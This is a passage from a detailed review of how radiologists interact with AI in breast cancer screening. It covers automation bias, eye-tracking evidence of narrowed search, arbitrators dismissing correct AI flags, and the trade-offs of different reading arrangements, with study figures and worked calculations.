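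Readers may also be more willing to overrule an AI than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI first reader with those who followed a human one. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI. The AI's first readings had lower specificity than the humans', so more of its errors were probably false alarms, which may be easier to correct than missed cancers. Final accuracy was still lower with an AI first reader (80.8%) than with a human one (85.0%).

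### Where the break-even point falls

The AI in Gommers's experiment missed 9 of the 75 cancers, or 12%. Full concurrent support raised the radiologists' sensitivity by 1.2 percentage points for the cancers the AI found and lowered it by 14.9 points for those it missed. On-request support raised it by 4.2 points and lowered it by 7.4. The break-even miss rates are therefore

$$\frac{1.2}{1.2+14.9}\approx 7\% \quad\text{(full concurrent)}, \qquad \frac{4.2}{4.2+7.4}\approx 36\% \quad\text{(on request)}.$$

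The AI's actual miss rate of 12% lies between the two, so overall sensitivity fell slightly with full concurrent support, from 73.3% to 72.6%, and rose to 76.1% with on-request support.

This is not good evidence that on-request support is safer. None of the four changes in sensitivity was statistically significant by the researchers' standard, which required a P value below about 0.017 because they compared three conditions. The 14.9-point loss came closest, with a P value of 0.03. The percentages are also based on few readings. Nine radiologists read nine missed cancers, giving 81 readings in each condition, and they flagged the cancer in 22 without AI, 16 with on-request support and 10 with full concurrent support. The gap between 16 and 10 is hard to attribute to the timing of the marks, since the AI displayed the same "low" category for these cancers in both AI conditions.

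The 7% figure also depends heavily on the 1.2-point gain, which is about seven extra detections in 594 readings. If full concurrent support had produced the same gain as on-request support, its break-even point would have been 22%. Averaging the gains and losses of the two kinds of support gives a break-even point of about 19%, which is probably a better guide than either figure alone but is still very uncertain.

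The significant changes in AUC are firmer evidence that wrong AI output harms reading. AUC is based on the radiologists' 1-to-100 ratings of how likely cancer was, so it also reflects changes in suspicion too small to alter a recall decision. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the AI changed how suspicious radiologists were, but much weaker evidence of how many more or fewer cancers they detected as a result.

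The loss was larger in the experiment by Taib and colleagues than in Gommers's (32 points against 14.9), but when reading alone, Taib's readers had also found more of the cancers the AI missed (71% against 27%). As a share of the missed cancers that readers could find alone, the loss was about 45% in Taib's experiment, compared with 55% in Gommers's with full concurrent support and 27% with on-request support.

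A 32-point loss in readers' sensitivity for the cancers the AI misses can be offset by a gain for the cancers it finds. That gain would have to be 4.4 points if the AI misses 12% of cancers, and 17 points if it misses 35%, as it did in Taib's test set.

### How the choice of cases decides the overall result

The table shows how overall sensitivity changes, in percentage points, with the share of cancers that the AI misses. Researchers set this share when they choose the cases. The gains and losses stay fixed at their values from Gommers's experiment.

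| Cancers the AI misses | Full concurrent support | On-request support |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.4 | +3.6 |
| 12% (the actual test set) | −0.7 | +2.8 |
| 20% | −2.0 | +1.9 |
| 35% | −4.4 | +0.1 |
| 50% | −6.9 | −1.6 |

The radiologists respond to the AI in the same way in every row, yet either form of support can appear helpful or harmful.

The choice of healthy women for the test set matters just as much. The AI in Gommers's study wrongly flagged 39 of the 75 healthy women (52%), whereas the Google system in AIMS recalled only 6.5% of all women screened. Specificity rose by about six points among the healthy women the AI cleared, but they made up less than half of the healthy group, so overall specificity rose by only one or two points. In real screening, the AI would correctly clear most healthy women, but specificity still would not rise by six points, because Dutch readers already clear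 98.7% of healthy women without AI.

Frequent errors may also change how readers treat the AI. It was wrong on 30% of the mammograms in the main part of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 32% in Gommers's and 47% in Taib's. In the chest X-ray experiment in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), it was wrong on 12 of 90 images, or 13%. Missed cancers are far rarer than this in screening. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, the AI misses 14 cancers. Gommers's radiologists typically read about 10,000 examinations a year, so each would see roughly 14 such cases in a year, while Taib's readers saw 14 in a set of 60 mammograms.

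Readers may therefore be warier of the AI in these experiments than at work. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to an AI performing well might not notice when an update to the software or the X-ray machine makes the AI perform worse. But readers may also check the AI's answer less carefully in an experiment than at work, because no woman's care is at stake.

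In the example, a reader working alone would find 5.7 of the 14 cancers that the AI misses. If the reader missed between 27% and 55% of those when using AI support, that would be roughly 1.6 to 3.1 more missed cancers per 10,000 women. To make up for this, support would have to help the reader find between 17% and 34% of the 9.2 cancers that the AI finds and the reader alone would miss. In Gommers's experiment, the net gain on such cancers was 21% with on-request support and 6% with full concurrent support.

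## How AI marks change where readers look

A reader who misses a cancer that the AI left unmarked may never have looked at it, or may have looked and judged it harmless. Researchers can tell which happened by recording the reader's eye movements, but not from the recall decision, which is the same in both cases.

### From infrared reflections to types of miss

An eye tracker sits in front of the screen. RSNA explains that two infrared lights illuminate the reader's eyes, a camera captures the reflections, and a computer uses them to work out where on the screen the reader is looking. Gommers and colleagues used a tracker that took 60 measurements a second. They recorded a fixation, meaning that the eyes were resting, when the gaze moved more slowly than 30 degrees of visual angle per second.

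Coverage is the share of the breast that lies close to a fixation, which Gommers and colleagues defined as within 2.5 degrees, or about 2.6 cm for someone sitting 60 cm from the screen. Time on the lesion is the total duration of fixations in a region around the tumour, and time to first fixation is how long the reader takes to first look there. The researchers extended that region 3 degrees beyond the tumour because neither the eye tracker nor their estimates of tumour size were exact.

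Researchers also use these measures to sort missed cancers into the search, recognition and decision errors that Kundel and colleagues distinguished. Gommers and colleagues set the cut-off between recognition and decision errors at one second of gaze in the lesion region. The region is large enough that some tumours count as looked at when the reader's gaze only passed near them, so the true number of search errors may be higher. Still, readers often look at lesions for a long time and miss them. In chest X-ray work reviewed in *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, readers who fixated on a lung nodule and still missed it had looked at it for 3.1 seconds on average.

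### Narrower search with older software

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked eye movements during searches with and without computer-aided detection, the forerunner of today's AI. According to Gommers, people with the software's marks searched a smaller area than people without them. Klein and colleagues later found that marks improved performance but reduced eye movements and shortened the search. These studies used older software or observers who were not radiologists, so they did not show how screening radiologists would search with a modern system.

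When readers search less of an image, they can miss targets that the software hasn't marked. In laboratory searches of mammograms, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that people were more likely to misidentify a mass when it lay outside the software's prompt. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* adds that over-reliance on marks seems to be particularly strong when they appear with the image, and weaker when they appear after the reader's initial decision.

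### Twelve radiologists with and without AI

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers et al., 2025) is the main study of gaze and modern AI in mammography. It came before the nine-radiologist experiment on the timing of marks and, unlike that experiment, did not deliberately include AI errors. Twelve Dutch screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then, at least 52 days later, with the AI system Transpara, which showed its risk category immediately and its marks only after a click.

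| Measure | Without AI | With AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 | <0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time on the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time to first fixation on the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |

With AI, the radiologists looked at the lesions for about a second longer and covered less of the breast, with coverage falling for ten of the twelve. They distinguished cancer from healthy cases better than they did without AI, but the AI alone did better still, with an AUC of 0.99, so the combination did not show complementarity.

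With AI, the radiologists' eyes did not reach the lesions any sooner. Gommers and colleagues think this is because the radiologists began with their usual search and turned to the marked regions only after clicking the button. Fixations covered 7.5% of the breast before the click and 4.7% after it. Total coverage was 9.5%, less than the sum of the two, because the radiologists looked at some areas both times. The researchers conclude that hiding the marks until the click seems to preserve radiologists' own search and may limit automation bias. But 7.5% is about a third less than the 11.1% the same radiologists covered without AI. They may have cut their own search short because they knew they could click to see the marks.

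### Which misses became rarer

The 12 radiologists made 900 readings of cancers in each condition. They missed 165 without AI and 115 with it. The table gives the types of miss, with approximate counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of miss | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Search error | 12.7% (21) | 8.7% (10) |
| Recognition error | 30.1% (50) | 20.5% (24) |
| Decision error | 57.2% (94) | 70.8% (81) |

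Search and recognition errors each fell by about half, while decision errors fell by only about a seventh. This fits the expectation that marks do least to correct decision errors. But the changes in the mix of errors were not statistically significant, even when the researchers moved the one-second cut-off.

The way errors are classified may also explain part of the rise in the share of decision errors. A mark draws the reader's eyes to a lesion, and if the reader inspects it for more than a second and then rejects the mark, the miss counts as a decision error. Without the mark, the same reader might have only glanced at the lesion, and the miss would have counted as a recognition error.

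### Hardly any AI misses to test

Gommers and colleagues also broke down the results by the AI's risk category. The numbers of women in the table are calculated from the numbers of readings.

| AI category | Women with cancer | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Healthy women | Specificity without AI | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | – | – | 47 | 93.8% | 98.2% |
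| Intermediate | 4 | 46% | 40% | 24 | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| Medium-high | 12 | 54.9% | 61.8% | 4 | 46% | 40% |
| Very high | 59 | 89.5% | 95.6% | 0 | – | – |

AI support prevented 50 misses, 43 of them among the 59 cancers that the AI rated very high risk. One of these cancers was a mass in a 67-year-old woman's right breast. Four of the 12 radiologists recalled her without AI, and nine did with it.

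The AI did not rate any of the cancers as low risk, so the study does not include the case that matters most for automation bias, a cancer that the AI cleared completely. The closest cases are the four cancers that the AI rated intermediate. The radiologists flagged these in 22 of 48 readings without AI and 19 of 48 with it, numbers too small for a statistical test.

Even that small drop comes from one woman, a 50-year-old with an ill-defined mass in her left breast. Eight radiologists recalled her without AI and four did with it, because five changed their decision to no recall and one changed to recall. For the other three intermediate cancers, the radiologists made a total of 15 detections with AI and 14 without. The woman's case looks like an omission error caused by an intermediate AI score, but radiologists also change their minds between two readings without AI.

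### Efficient attention or a gap in the search

Gommers and colleagues interpret the lower coverage as a more efficient search. They point out that experienced radiologists also cover less of an image than inexperienced ones and perform better. But they acknowledge that a reader who looks at less of the breast may be more likely to miss a cancer the AI has not detected.

The rise in AUC does not help decide between the two. The AI put 71 of the 75 cancers in its two highest categories, so radiologists who simply followed it would have improved on this test set no matter how poorly they searched the rest of the breast.

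With AI, the radiologists spent 20.1 seconds on examinations in the low category, down from 25.1, and 47.2 seconds on those in the medium-high category, up from 36.7. This would save time in screening, where most examinations are low risk. But a cancer that the AI misses is likely to be in the low category, so radiologists would spend less time on it.

However, coverage is a crude measure of how well someone has searched. Even without AI, almost nine tenths of the breast lay outside the circles around the fixations, yet the radiologists found 82% of the cancers. They must have ruled out much of the tissue with peripheral vision. The tissue they stopped looking at when they had AI may not have needed a direct look.

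Some cancers that are difficult for AI may need little attention from a radiologist. In *Visual search behaviour of readers interpreting mammograms with known different difficulty*, Jiang, Trieu and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 20 readers on 60 mammograms graded by difficulty for radiologists and for an AI model. Fixations were shortest on cases that were easy for both, and next shortest on cases that were difficult only for the AI. A reader who searches quickly could still catch a cancer that is difficult only for the AI, if they look near it.

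It is also uncertain how much of the narrowing the AI caused. All 12 radiologists read with AI last, and had already read the same mammograms in three different orders for an earlier study. People search familiar images differently, even when they do not consciously recognise them. Gommers and colleagues cite research in which memory had no significant effect on reading performance, but memory could still have affected eye movements.

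### Too small a change to explain the losses

Narrower search seems too small an effect to be the main cause of omission errors. Coverage fell by about 14% of its original value. If a reader's chance of looking at an unmarked cancer fell by the same proportion, the reader would lose about 14% of the AI-missed cancers that they could have found alone. In the experiments by Taib and colleagues and by Gommers that included such cancers, readers lost between 27% and 55%. Coverage may have fallen further on examinations without marks, but reading time on low-risk examinations fell by only 20%, which would not be enough either. This comparison is rough because it mixes different readers and test sets, but it suggests that much of the harm happens after the reader has looked at the lesion, when they take the absence of a mark as evidence that it is benign. In the gaze recordings of Taib and colleagues,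 fixations on AI-missed cancers became only about 6% less frequent, which fits this explanation.

A small study of chest X-rays suggests that AI marks can widen a reader's search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 images with and without boxes that imitated an AI's marks. The researchers analysed eye movements on the 96 images where a box correctly surrounded a lung nodule or mass. With the boxes, coverage of the lungs rose by 10.5 percentage points and reading took 4.9 seconds longer, but the radiologists' eyes reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner.

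Marks therefore do not always narrow the search. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports a similar pattern for CT scans of the bowel, where marks led readers to polyps sooner but made them spend more time on the scan. However, all three of Matsumoto's readers had the boxes in their first session, so they may have searched more thoroughly because the images were new.

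Twelve of the chest X-rays contained a lesion but no box. Two of the radiologists found slightly more of these lesions in the session with boxes than in the session without them (8 against 7, and 7 against 5). The third found 2 with boxes and 8 without. On the 96 correctly boxed images, this radiologist covered a median of 53% of the lungs with boxes and 47% without them. If coverage also rose on the 12 unboxed images, a tendency to trust the boxes would explain the extra misses better than a narrower search would, but this is based on one reader and 12 images.

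### Data that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would use cancers that the AI missed and whose exact positions are known, and have readers examine the images with and without AI in random order. Researchers could then count each type of error on these cancers. If narrower search causes the harm, search errors should increase because readers' eyes no longer reach the tumour. If readers defer to the AI, decision errors should increase while the time they spend looking at the tumour stays about the same. If the search is only more efficient, neither type of error should increase.

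Gommers's nine-radiologist experiment meets most of these conditions. It also recorded eye movements, and Gommers plans to analyse how they were affected by the AI's accuracy and the timing of its marks. But full concurrent support added only 12 misses in 81 readings of cancers that the AI missed, so there is little harm to explain. The recordings by Taib and colleagues cover more such cancers, but they would help only if the team can determine whether each reader's gaze reached each tumour. Even then, the fixed order of the two rounds would be a problem.

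Cancer is rarer in screening than it was in either experiment. In an editorial on the 12-radiologist study, Jeremy Wolfe, who worked on the 2012 experiment, calls for a test in a real screening population because readers miss more cancers when cancer is rare (quoted in Hall, 2025, *Mammography Study*). Radiologists in screening have less reason to keep looking when the AI shows no marks, so their search could narrow further than it did in the laboratory.

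## Why readers reject correct AI findings

AI support also fails when the software marks a cancer correctly and the reader dismisses it as harmless. In many European programmes, radiologists decide whether to dismiss an AI flag during arbitration, after one or both readers have cleared the examination. Three recent studies recorded what radiologists did with these flags.

### Recalls after an AI flag and after a radiologist's flag

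*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) analysed the consensus discussions in the Swedish study that added AI as a third reader. Between April 2021 and June 2022, two radiologists and Lunit's software each read the mammograms of 54,991 women. The 5,489 examinations flagged by at least one of the three went to consensus discussion.

| Who flagged the examination | Examinations | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers as a share of recalls |
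|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% |

The panel recalled women about three times as often when only one radiologist had flagged them as when only the AI had. But among the women recalled, those flagged only by the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer. Examinations with two flags followed the same pattern. Overall, there were 18 cancers among the 623 recalled women whom only radiologists had flagged, and 80 among the 330 whom the AI and at most one radiologist had flagged.

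The difference remains when very early cancers are excluded. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that 13% of the women recalled after an AI flag alone had invasive cancer, compared with 3.1% of those recalled after a flag from one radiologist. One woman flagged only by the AI was 55 and had a 9 mm invasive tumour that had spread to a lymph node.

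Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the panel gave less weight to the software's flags than to a fellow radiologist's. A panel that wants stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag will recall only the most suspicious of the flagged cases. Few of the women flagged by AI will be recalled, many of those recalled will have cancer, and some women with less obvious cancers will be sent home. The figures in the table are consistent with this explanation.

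### Why the recall figures cannot settle the matter

A panel that applied the same standard to AI and radiologist flags could also have produced these figures. For example, 1,800 of the AI-only flags might have pointed to findings a radiologist can readily recognise as harmless, such as calcified blood vessels, and 86 to worrying ones. The panel would then be right to recall only the 86. If the radiologists' own flags were mostly borderline findings, the same standard would lead to many more recalls and a lower share of cancers among them. Under-reliance means applying a stricter threshold to AI flags, which would show in the least suspicious cases the panel recalled. The 22% and 3.4% are averages over everyone recalled, so they can't show whether the thresholds differed.

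The researchers themselves raise a similar objection in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, acknowledging that the AI may flag signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, so the low recall rate may not come from mistrust. They planned to count interval cancers once enough time had passed.

That count would cover the women whose flags the panel dismissed: 1,800 flagged only by the AI and 1,595 flagged only by a single radiologist. A clearly higher rate of interval cancers in the AI group would be strong evidence of under-reliance, provided the AI had marked the spots where the cancers later appeared. If 1% of the AI group developed cancer at a spot the AI had marked, the panel would have dismissed 18 cancers, almost as many as the 19 it found.

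Even an ideal panel would dismiss most AI-only flags. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, with a correlation of 0.4 between the reader's and the AI's misses, the AI alone flags 9.2 cancers and 482 healthy women, so about 2% of these flags are correct. In ScreenTrustCAD, the panel found cancer in 1% of the women whom the AI flagged and both radiologists cleared.

A German study weakly supports the view that the Swedish panel missed few cancers when it dismissed AI flags. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the consensus panel reviewed 861 examinations that only the AI had flagged. It recalled 149 of these women (17%), nearly four times the Swedish proportion, and found 10 cancers. That is 1.2% of the AI-only flags, hardly more than in Sweden. If the Swedish panel had dismissed many cancers that further tests could have found, the German panel, which recalled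 a much larger share of women, should have found more. The evidence is weak because the numbers are small and the two studies used different software.

### Overruled recalls in the British arbitration study

AIMS, the British research programme that tested Google's system, included the follow-up that ScreenTrustCAD lacked. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) selected 50,000 women from two London screening centres, of whom 45,602 remained after exclusions, with 39 months of follow-up. They compared the two original human readers with the first reader paired with the AI.

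Each of the 8,732 times a centre's rules called for arbitration, two readers from a group of 22 looked at the images together and decided whether to recall the woman. They could see earlier mammograms, the original readers' notes and, in the AI arm, the AI's marks. Their decisions did not affect anyone's care.

After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two humans, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. The AI arm was non-inferior, meaning the researchers could rule out a loss of more than five percentage points in either measure. Sensitivity was low in both arms because of the long follow-up. The table gives the number of cancers flagged, calculated from the published percentages.

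| Cancers | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Next-round (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |

Before arbitration, the pair of one human reader and the AI had flagged 73 more interval and next-round cancers than the pair of two human readers. After arbitration, the difference was only 10, so most of the AI's potential to find cancers earlier was lost.

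Part of the loss happens because interval and next-round cancers are hard to recognise, whether a human or the AI flags them. Arbitrators dropped 59% of those that the two humans had flagged, compared with 75% of those that the human and the AI had flagged. The difference may reflect less trust in the AI, but the two groups of cancers are not equivalent. In most of the cases that a human had flagged, the original programme had already considered the suspicion and dismissed it.

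### How many of the 93 the AI had really found

Arbitrators overruled the AI's recall of 93 women who had cancer. Of these cancers, 13 were screen-detected, 28 were interval cancers and 52 came to light in the next round. But a recall can be correct for the woman and wrong about the lesion. Warren and colleagues could check the location in 84 cases:

- In 24, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else.
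- In 20, it had marked the cancer and at least one harmless area.
- In 4, the woman had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked one correctly and missed another.
- In 36, it had not marked the cancer at all.

The arbitrators who dismissed those last 36 flags may have judged the marked tissue correctly. Up to 48 of the 84 cases could be examples of under-reliance, and the 24 with only a correct mark are the clearest.

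Along with these losses, arbitration had the large benefit of preventing false alarms. The AI had wrongly recalled 3,124 healthy women whose examinations went to arbitration, and the arbitrators overruled 2,307 of those recalls (74%), or about 25 for every correct recall they overruled. However, about 3.3% of the women whose AI recall was overruled went on to have an interval or next-round cancer, roughly four times the rate among all women without a screen-detected cancer.

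Two features of the task made it hard for arbitrators to accept correct flags. The software drew boxes around suspicious areas but displayed no scores, so arbitrators could not distinguish a high-scoring mark from one that barely passed the threshold. Also, only 584 of the 8,732 arbitrations involved a woman with cancer, and readers demand stronger evidence when cancer is rare.

Earlier mammograms probably mattered too. They were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with 51% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. The AI does not use earlier images, so an arbitrator who sees that a marked area has not changed for three years has a good reason to overrule the AI. This reasoning is usually right, but it fails for slow-growing cancers.

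Warren and colleagues also suggest that false marks distracted the arbitrators. The overruled cancer cases averaged 1.27 false marks, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. This evidence is partly circular, because every mark counts as false in the 36 cases where the AI missed the tumour. The 20 cases with both correct and false marks fit the explanation better, but the study did not test whether removing the false marks would have changed the decisions.

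Of the 21 readers who completed a survey after the study, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the software, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve said it flagged too many calcifications, and twelve considered it unreliable when earlier images existed. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before the study, though all had watched a ten-minute video and reviewed 100 training cases that showed both the AI's answer and the correct answer. With more experience, they might have learned which marks to take seriously.

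### Is it the AI or the finding that readers doubt?

Neither study can separate distrust of AI from doubts about what it marked, because the readers knew which flags came from software. An experiment in Strasbourg, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, hid the source of the flags in half of the readings. Four radiologists each acted as second reader for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw boxes drawn by a first reader, either the AI or one of five other radiologists, and could accept, remove or add boxes, with no further arbitration. The experiment randomized who the first reader was and whether the second reader was told.

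| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 83.6% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Human first readers alone, average | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Final decision after an AI first reading | 85.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Final decision after a human first reading | 90.7% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

The third row shows results after the second readers corrected many of the AI's mistakes. The AI alone was less accurate, although the paper's abstract presents the row as the AI's own performance.

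Readers corrected the AI's mistakes rather well. After adjustment for whether the first reading was correct, their odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from AI. Without the adjustment, their odds were a quarter lower after an AI reading, because the AI made more mistakes to begin with.

The advantage came mainly from removing false alarms and depended on what the AI had marked. Second readers rejected 63% of the AI's marks on large benign calcifications, 46% on small ones, and 21% on benign masses. They may have found the AI's typical false alarms easy to recognise, whatever they thought of the software.

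Second readers corrected the first reader in 19.1% of readings when they knew whether that reader was human or AI, and in 13.6% when they did not. The paper presents this as evidence that knowing a reading came from AI encourages scrutiny. But the published test statistic fits 84 corrections in 440 readings against 60 in 440, and these 880 readings are the whole experiment. The comparison therefore includes cases where second readers learned that the first reader was human, so it cannot show that knowing the reading came from AI made the difference.

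Second readers also dismissed 13 correct marks on cancers. All 13 came from the AI, and they dismissed none of the correct marks made by a human first reader. Distrust of software may not explain this, because they dismissed seven of the 13 when they knew the source and six when they did not. Readers may sometimes have guessed that a set of boxes came from the AI because it contained so many false alarms. If they did not, something about the marks themselves must explain the dismissals. The dismissed cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm, and some appeared alongside a false mark on the other breast.

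This evidence comes from only 13 readings, in a test set where more than a third of the women had cancer, but it is the best available on this question. It suggests that readers reject correct marks more because the marks are unconvincing than because of prejudice against AI. If so, telling readers less about where a mark came from would do little to keep such cancers from being missed. Showing them why the software marked a spot as suspicious might do more.

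### Giving the AI too little weight

Readers can undervalue an AI's answers even if they aren't prejudiced against AI. Agarwal and colleagues found that the chest X-ray readers they studied gave the AI's answers too little weight, a mistake the researchers call automation neglect. The readers also ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own.

In the screening example, the AI flags 80% of cancers and 5% of healthy women, so a flag is 16 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. Among women the reader has cleared, the AI flags only 52% of cancers because its misses overlap with the reader's, so a flag is only about 10 times as common in women with cancer.

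Suppose a reader has cleared a woman but still thinks there is a 1% chance that she has cancer, and would recall her if that chance were above 5%. The table shows what the reader would conclude from an AI flag. "Half weight" means setting $b$ to 0.5 in the researchers' formula, which replaces the multiplier with its square root.

| How the reader uses the AI flag | Odds multiplied by | Estimated chance of cancer | Decision |
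|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 10 | 9% | Recall |
| Full weight, ignoring the overlap | 16 | 14% | Recall |
| Half weight, allowing for the overlap | 3.2 | 3% | No recall |
| Half weight, ignoring the overlap | 4 | 4% | No recall |

Ignoring the overlap makes the reader overrate the flag, which partly offsets the low weight they give it. In this example the offset is too small, and the reader dismisses a woman who should be recalled. The half weight is an assumption for illustration, and the real weight in mammography is unknown. The radiologists in Agarwal's study also saw exact probabilities for chest diseases, while a screening panel often sees only a box.

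People still seem to underweight AI advice when it is given in words instead of probabilities. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found this pattern, called automation neglect, in an experiment. Participants gave the AI more weight when they believed it was more accurate.

Screening gives readers little reason to trust AI flags. In ScreenTrustCAD, the panel saw about 100 AI-only flags for each cancer it found among them. Panel members who remember mostly false alarms may expect the next flag to be false, and they will usually be right. If they call back few AI-flagged women for further tests, they also get little feedback that could change their minds.

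Agarwal and colleagues also found that AI predictions helped radiologists who were uncertain and harmed those who were confident. If only the AI has flagged a woman, both radiologists were confident enough to clear her. The panel therefore has to weigh the AI's finding in the kind of case where radiologists in the experiment used AI predictions badly.

### Differences between readers

Radiologists differ in how much AI help improves their work, and it is hard to predict who will benefit. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 radiologists who looked for 15 kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays. It measured error as the gap, in percentage points, between a radiologist's estimated probability of an abnormality and the experts' estimate. Radiologists' average errors without AI ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points.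 With AI, the change in average error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase.

Some of this spread is due to chance. After a statistical correction for chance, the half of the radiologists who benefited most improved by an average of 0.47 points, and the other half got worse by 0.36. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

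Unaided skill also did not predict how much a radiologist benefited from AI. Measuring both on the same images makes weak readers appear to gain the most, because a radiologist who happens to do badly without AI will probably do better on those images next time, with or without help. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

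These results can be reconciled with the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which very experienced radiologists were the best at resisting wrong AI suggestions. A senior radiologist who resists correct suggestions just as firmly gains nothing on balance. The overall change in error that Yu and colleagues measured reflects responses to both correct and wrong suggestions, so a radiologist who did not benefit may have followed the AI too often or too rarely. A programme would have to test its readers on cases with known outcomes to find out which.

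### Rejection after years of use

Radiologists may reject fewer AI findings as they get used to the software. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed an American hospital system that began using AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The data cover 117,063 CT scans and 389 radiologists, before and after the AI was introduced. The scans were for diagnosis, not screening; doctors ordered each one because they suspected a clot.

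In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

Radiologists may have rejected fewer of the AI's findings because they learned that these were usually correct. They may also have checked less carefully, which would be automation bias, or feared being blamed for overruling a correct alert. The vendor improved how the software displayed its findings during the same period, which may have made correct ones easier to recognise. The researchers cannot distinguish these explanations because they had no independent check on whether the radiologist or the AI was right.

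Of the patients whose scans the AI had read, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. In this group, when the radiologist had rejected a positive AI finding on the first scan, the same disagreement did not recur on the second. But a clot can shrink or a new one can form in that time, so repeat scans are only weak evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI was right about the first scan.

The software recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over its preview of a suspected clot. Those who did so for about a quarter of the alerts agreed with the AI's positive findings 91% of the time, compared with 81% both for those who rarely did so and for those who did so most often. Radiologists who rarely viewed the previews may have been ignoring the alerts, while those who viewed them most often may have been checking the alerts and finding fault.

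Mammography readers might not come to trust AI as the radiologists in the hospital study did. Those radiologists confirmed 84% of the AI's positive findings, so they had reasons to trust it every working week. In ScreenTrustCAD, 217 (7%) of the 3,002 women whose examinations the software flagged turned out to have cancer. A reader with that experience would still expect most flags to be false.

Not every radiologist in the hospital study kept agreeing more with the AI over time. Among the most sceptical, the rejection rate for its positive findings fell from about 65% in the first year to about 30% by the second, then rose to around 50% by the fifth.

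## Ways of arranging the reading so that one party catches the other's misses

A screening programme that buys an AI system has to decide who reads first, who sees whose answer and who settles disagreements. Those choices matter a great deal for cancers that only a radiologist or only the AI would find, but little for those that both would find or both would miss. In the earlier example of 70 cancers, the reader finds 5.7 that the AI misses, and the AI finds 9.2 that the reader misses. The table shows what happens to such cancers under seven arrangements.

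| Arrangement | A cancer only a radiologist would find | A cancer only the AI would find |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent support | Found, unless the missing mark reassures the reader | Found if the reader accepts the mark |
| AI replaces the second reader | Found if the remaining reader sees it and arbitration upholds the recall | Found if arbitration upholds the AI's flag |
| AI as third reader | Found if the consensus meeting agrees, as without AI | Found if the consensus meeting accepts the AI's flag |
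| Alert after a negative decision | Found as without AI, since no alert appears | Found if a radiologist or review panel accepts the alert |
| Triage to a single reader | Found only if that one reader sees it | Goes to two readers, who miss it unless a mark helps them |
| Triage to no reader | Lost if the AI scores it low | Goes to readers, who miss it unless a mark helps them |
| AI decides only when certain | Lost if the AI is confidently wrong | Recalled directly if the AI is certain, otherwise missed |

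Concurrent support can make readers miss cancers that only a radiologist would find, because the image they see has no mark on the tumour. In the experiments with AI errors, readers missed 27% to 55% of these cancers, and hiding the marks until the reader asked for them did not clearly help. The other arrangements can keep the AI's output out of the first reading, so their misses occur at other points.

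### The AI as second or third reader

Kelly and colleagues estimated that replacing the second radiologist with AI would cut reading time by 32%. But this also removes the only person who would have found certain cancers, such as the 40 that both the first reader and the AI missed in the team's simulation. Warren and colleagues found with real readers that arbitration then eliminates most of the AI's advantage in detecting interval and next-round cancers.

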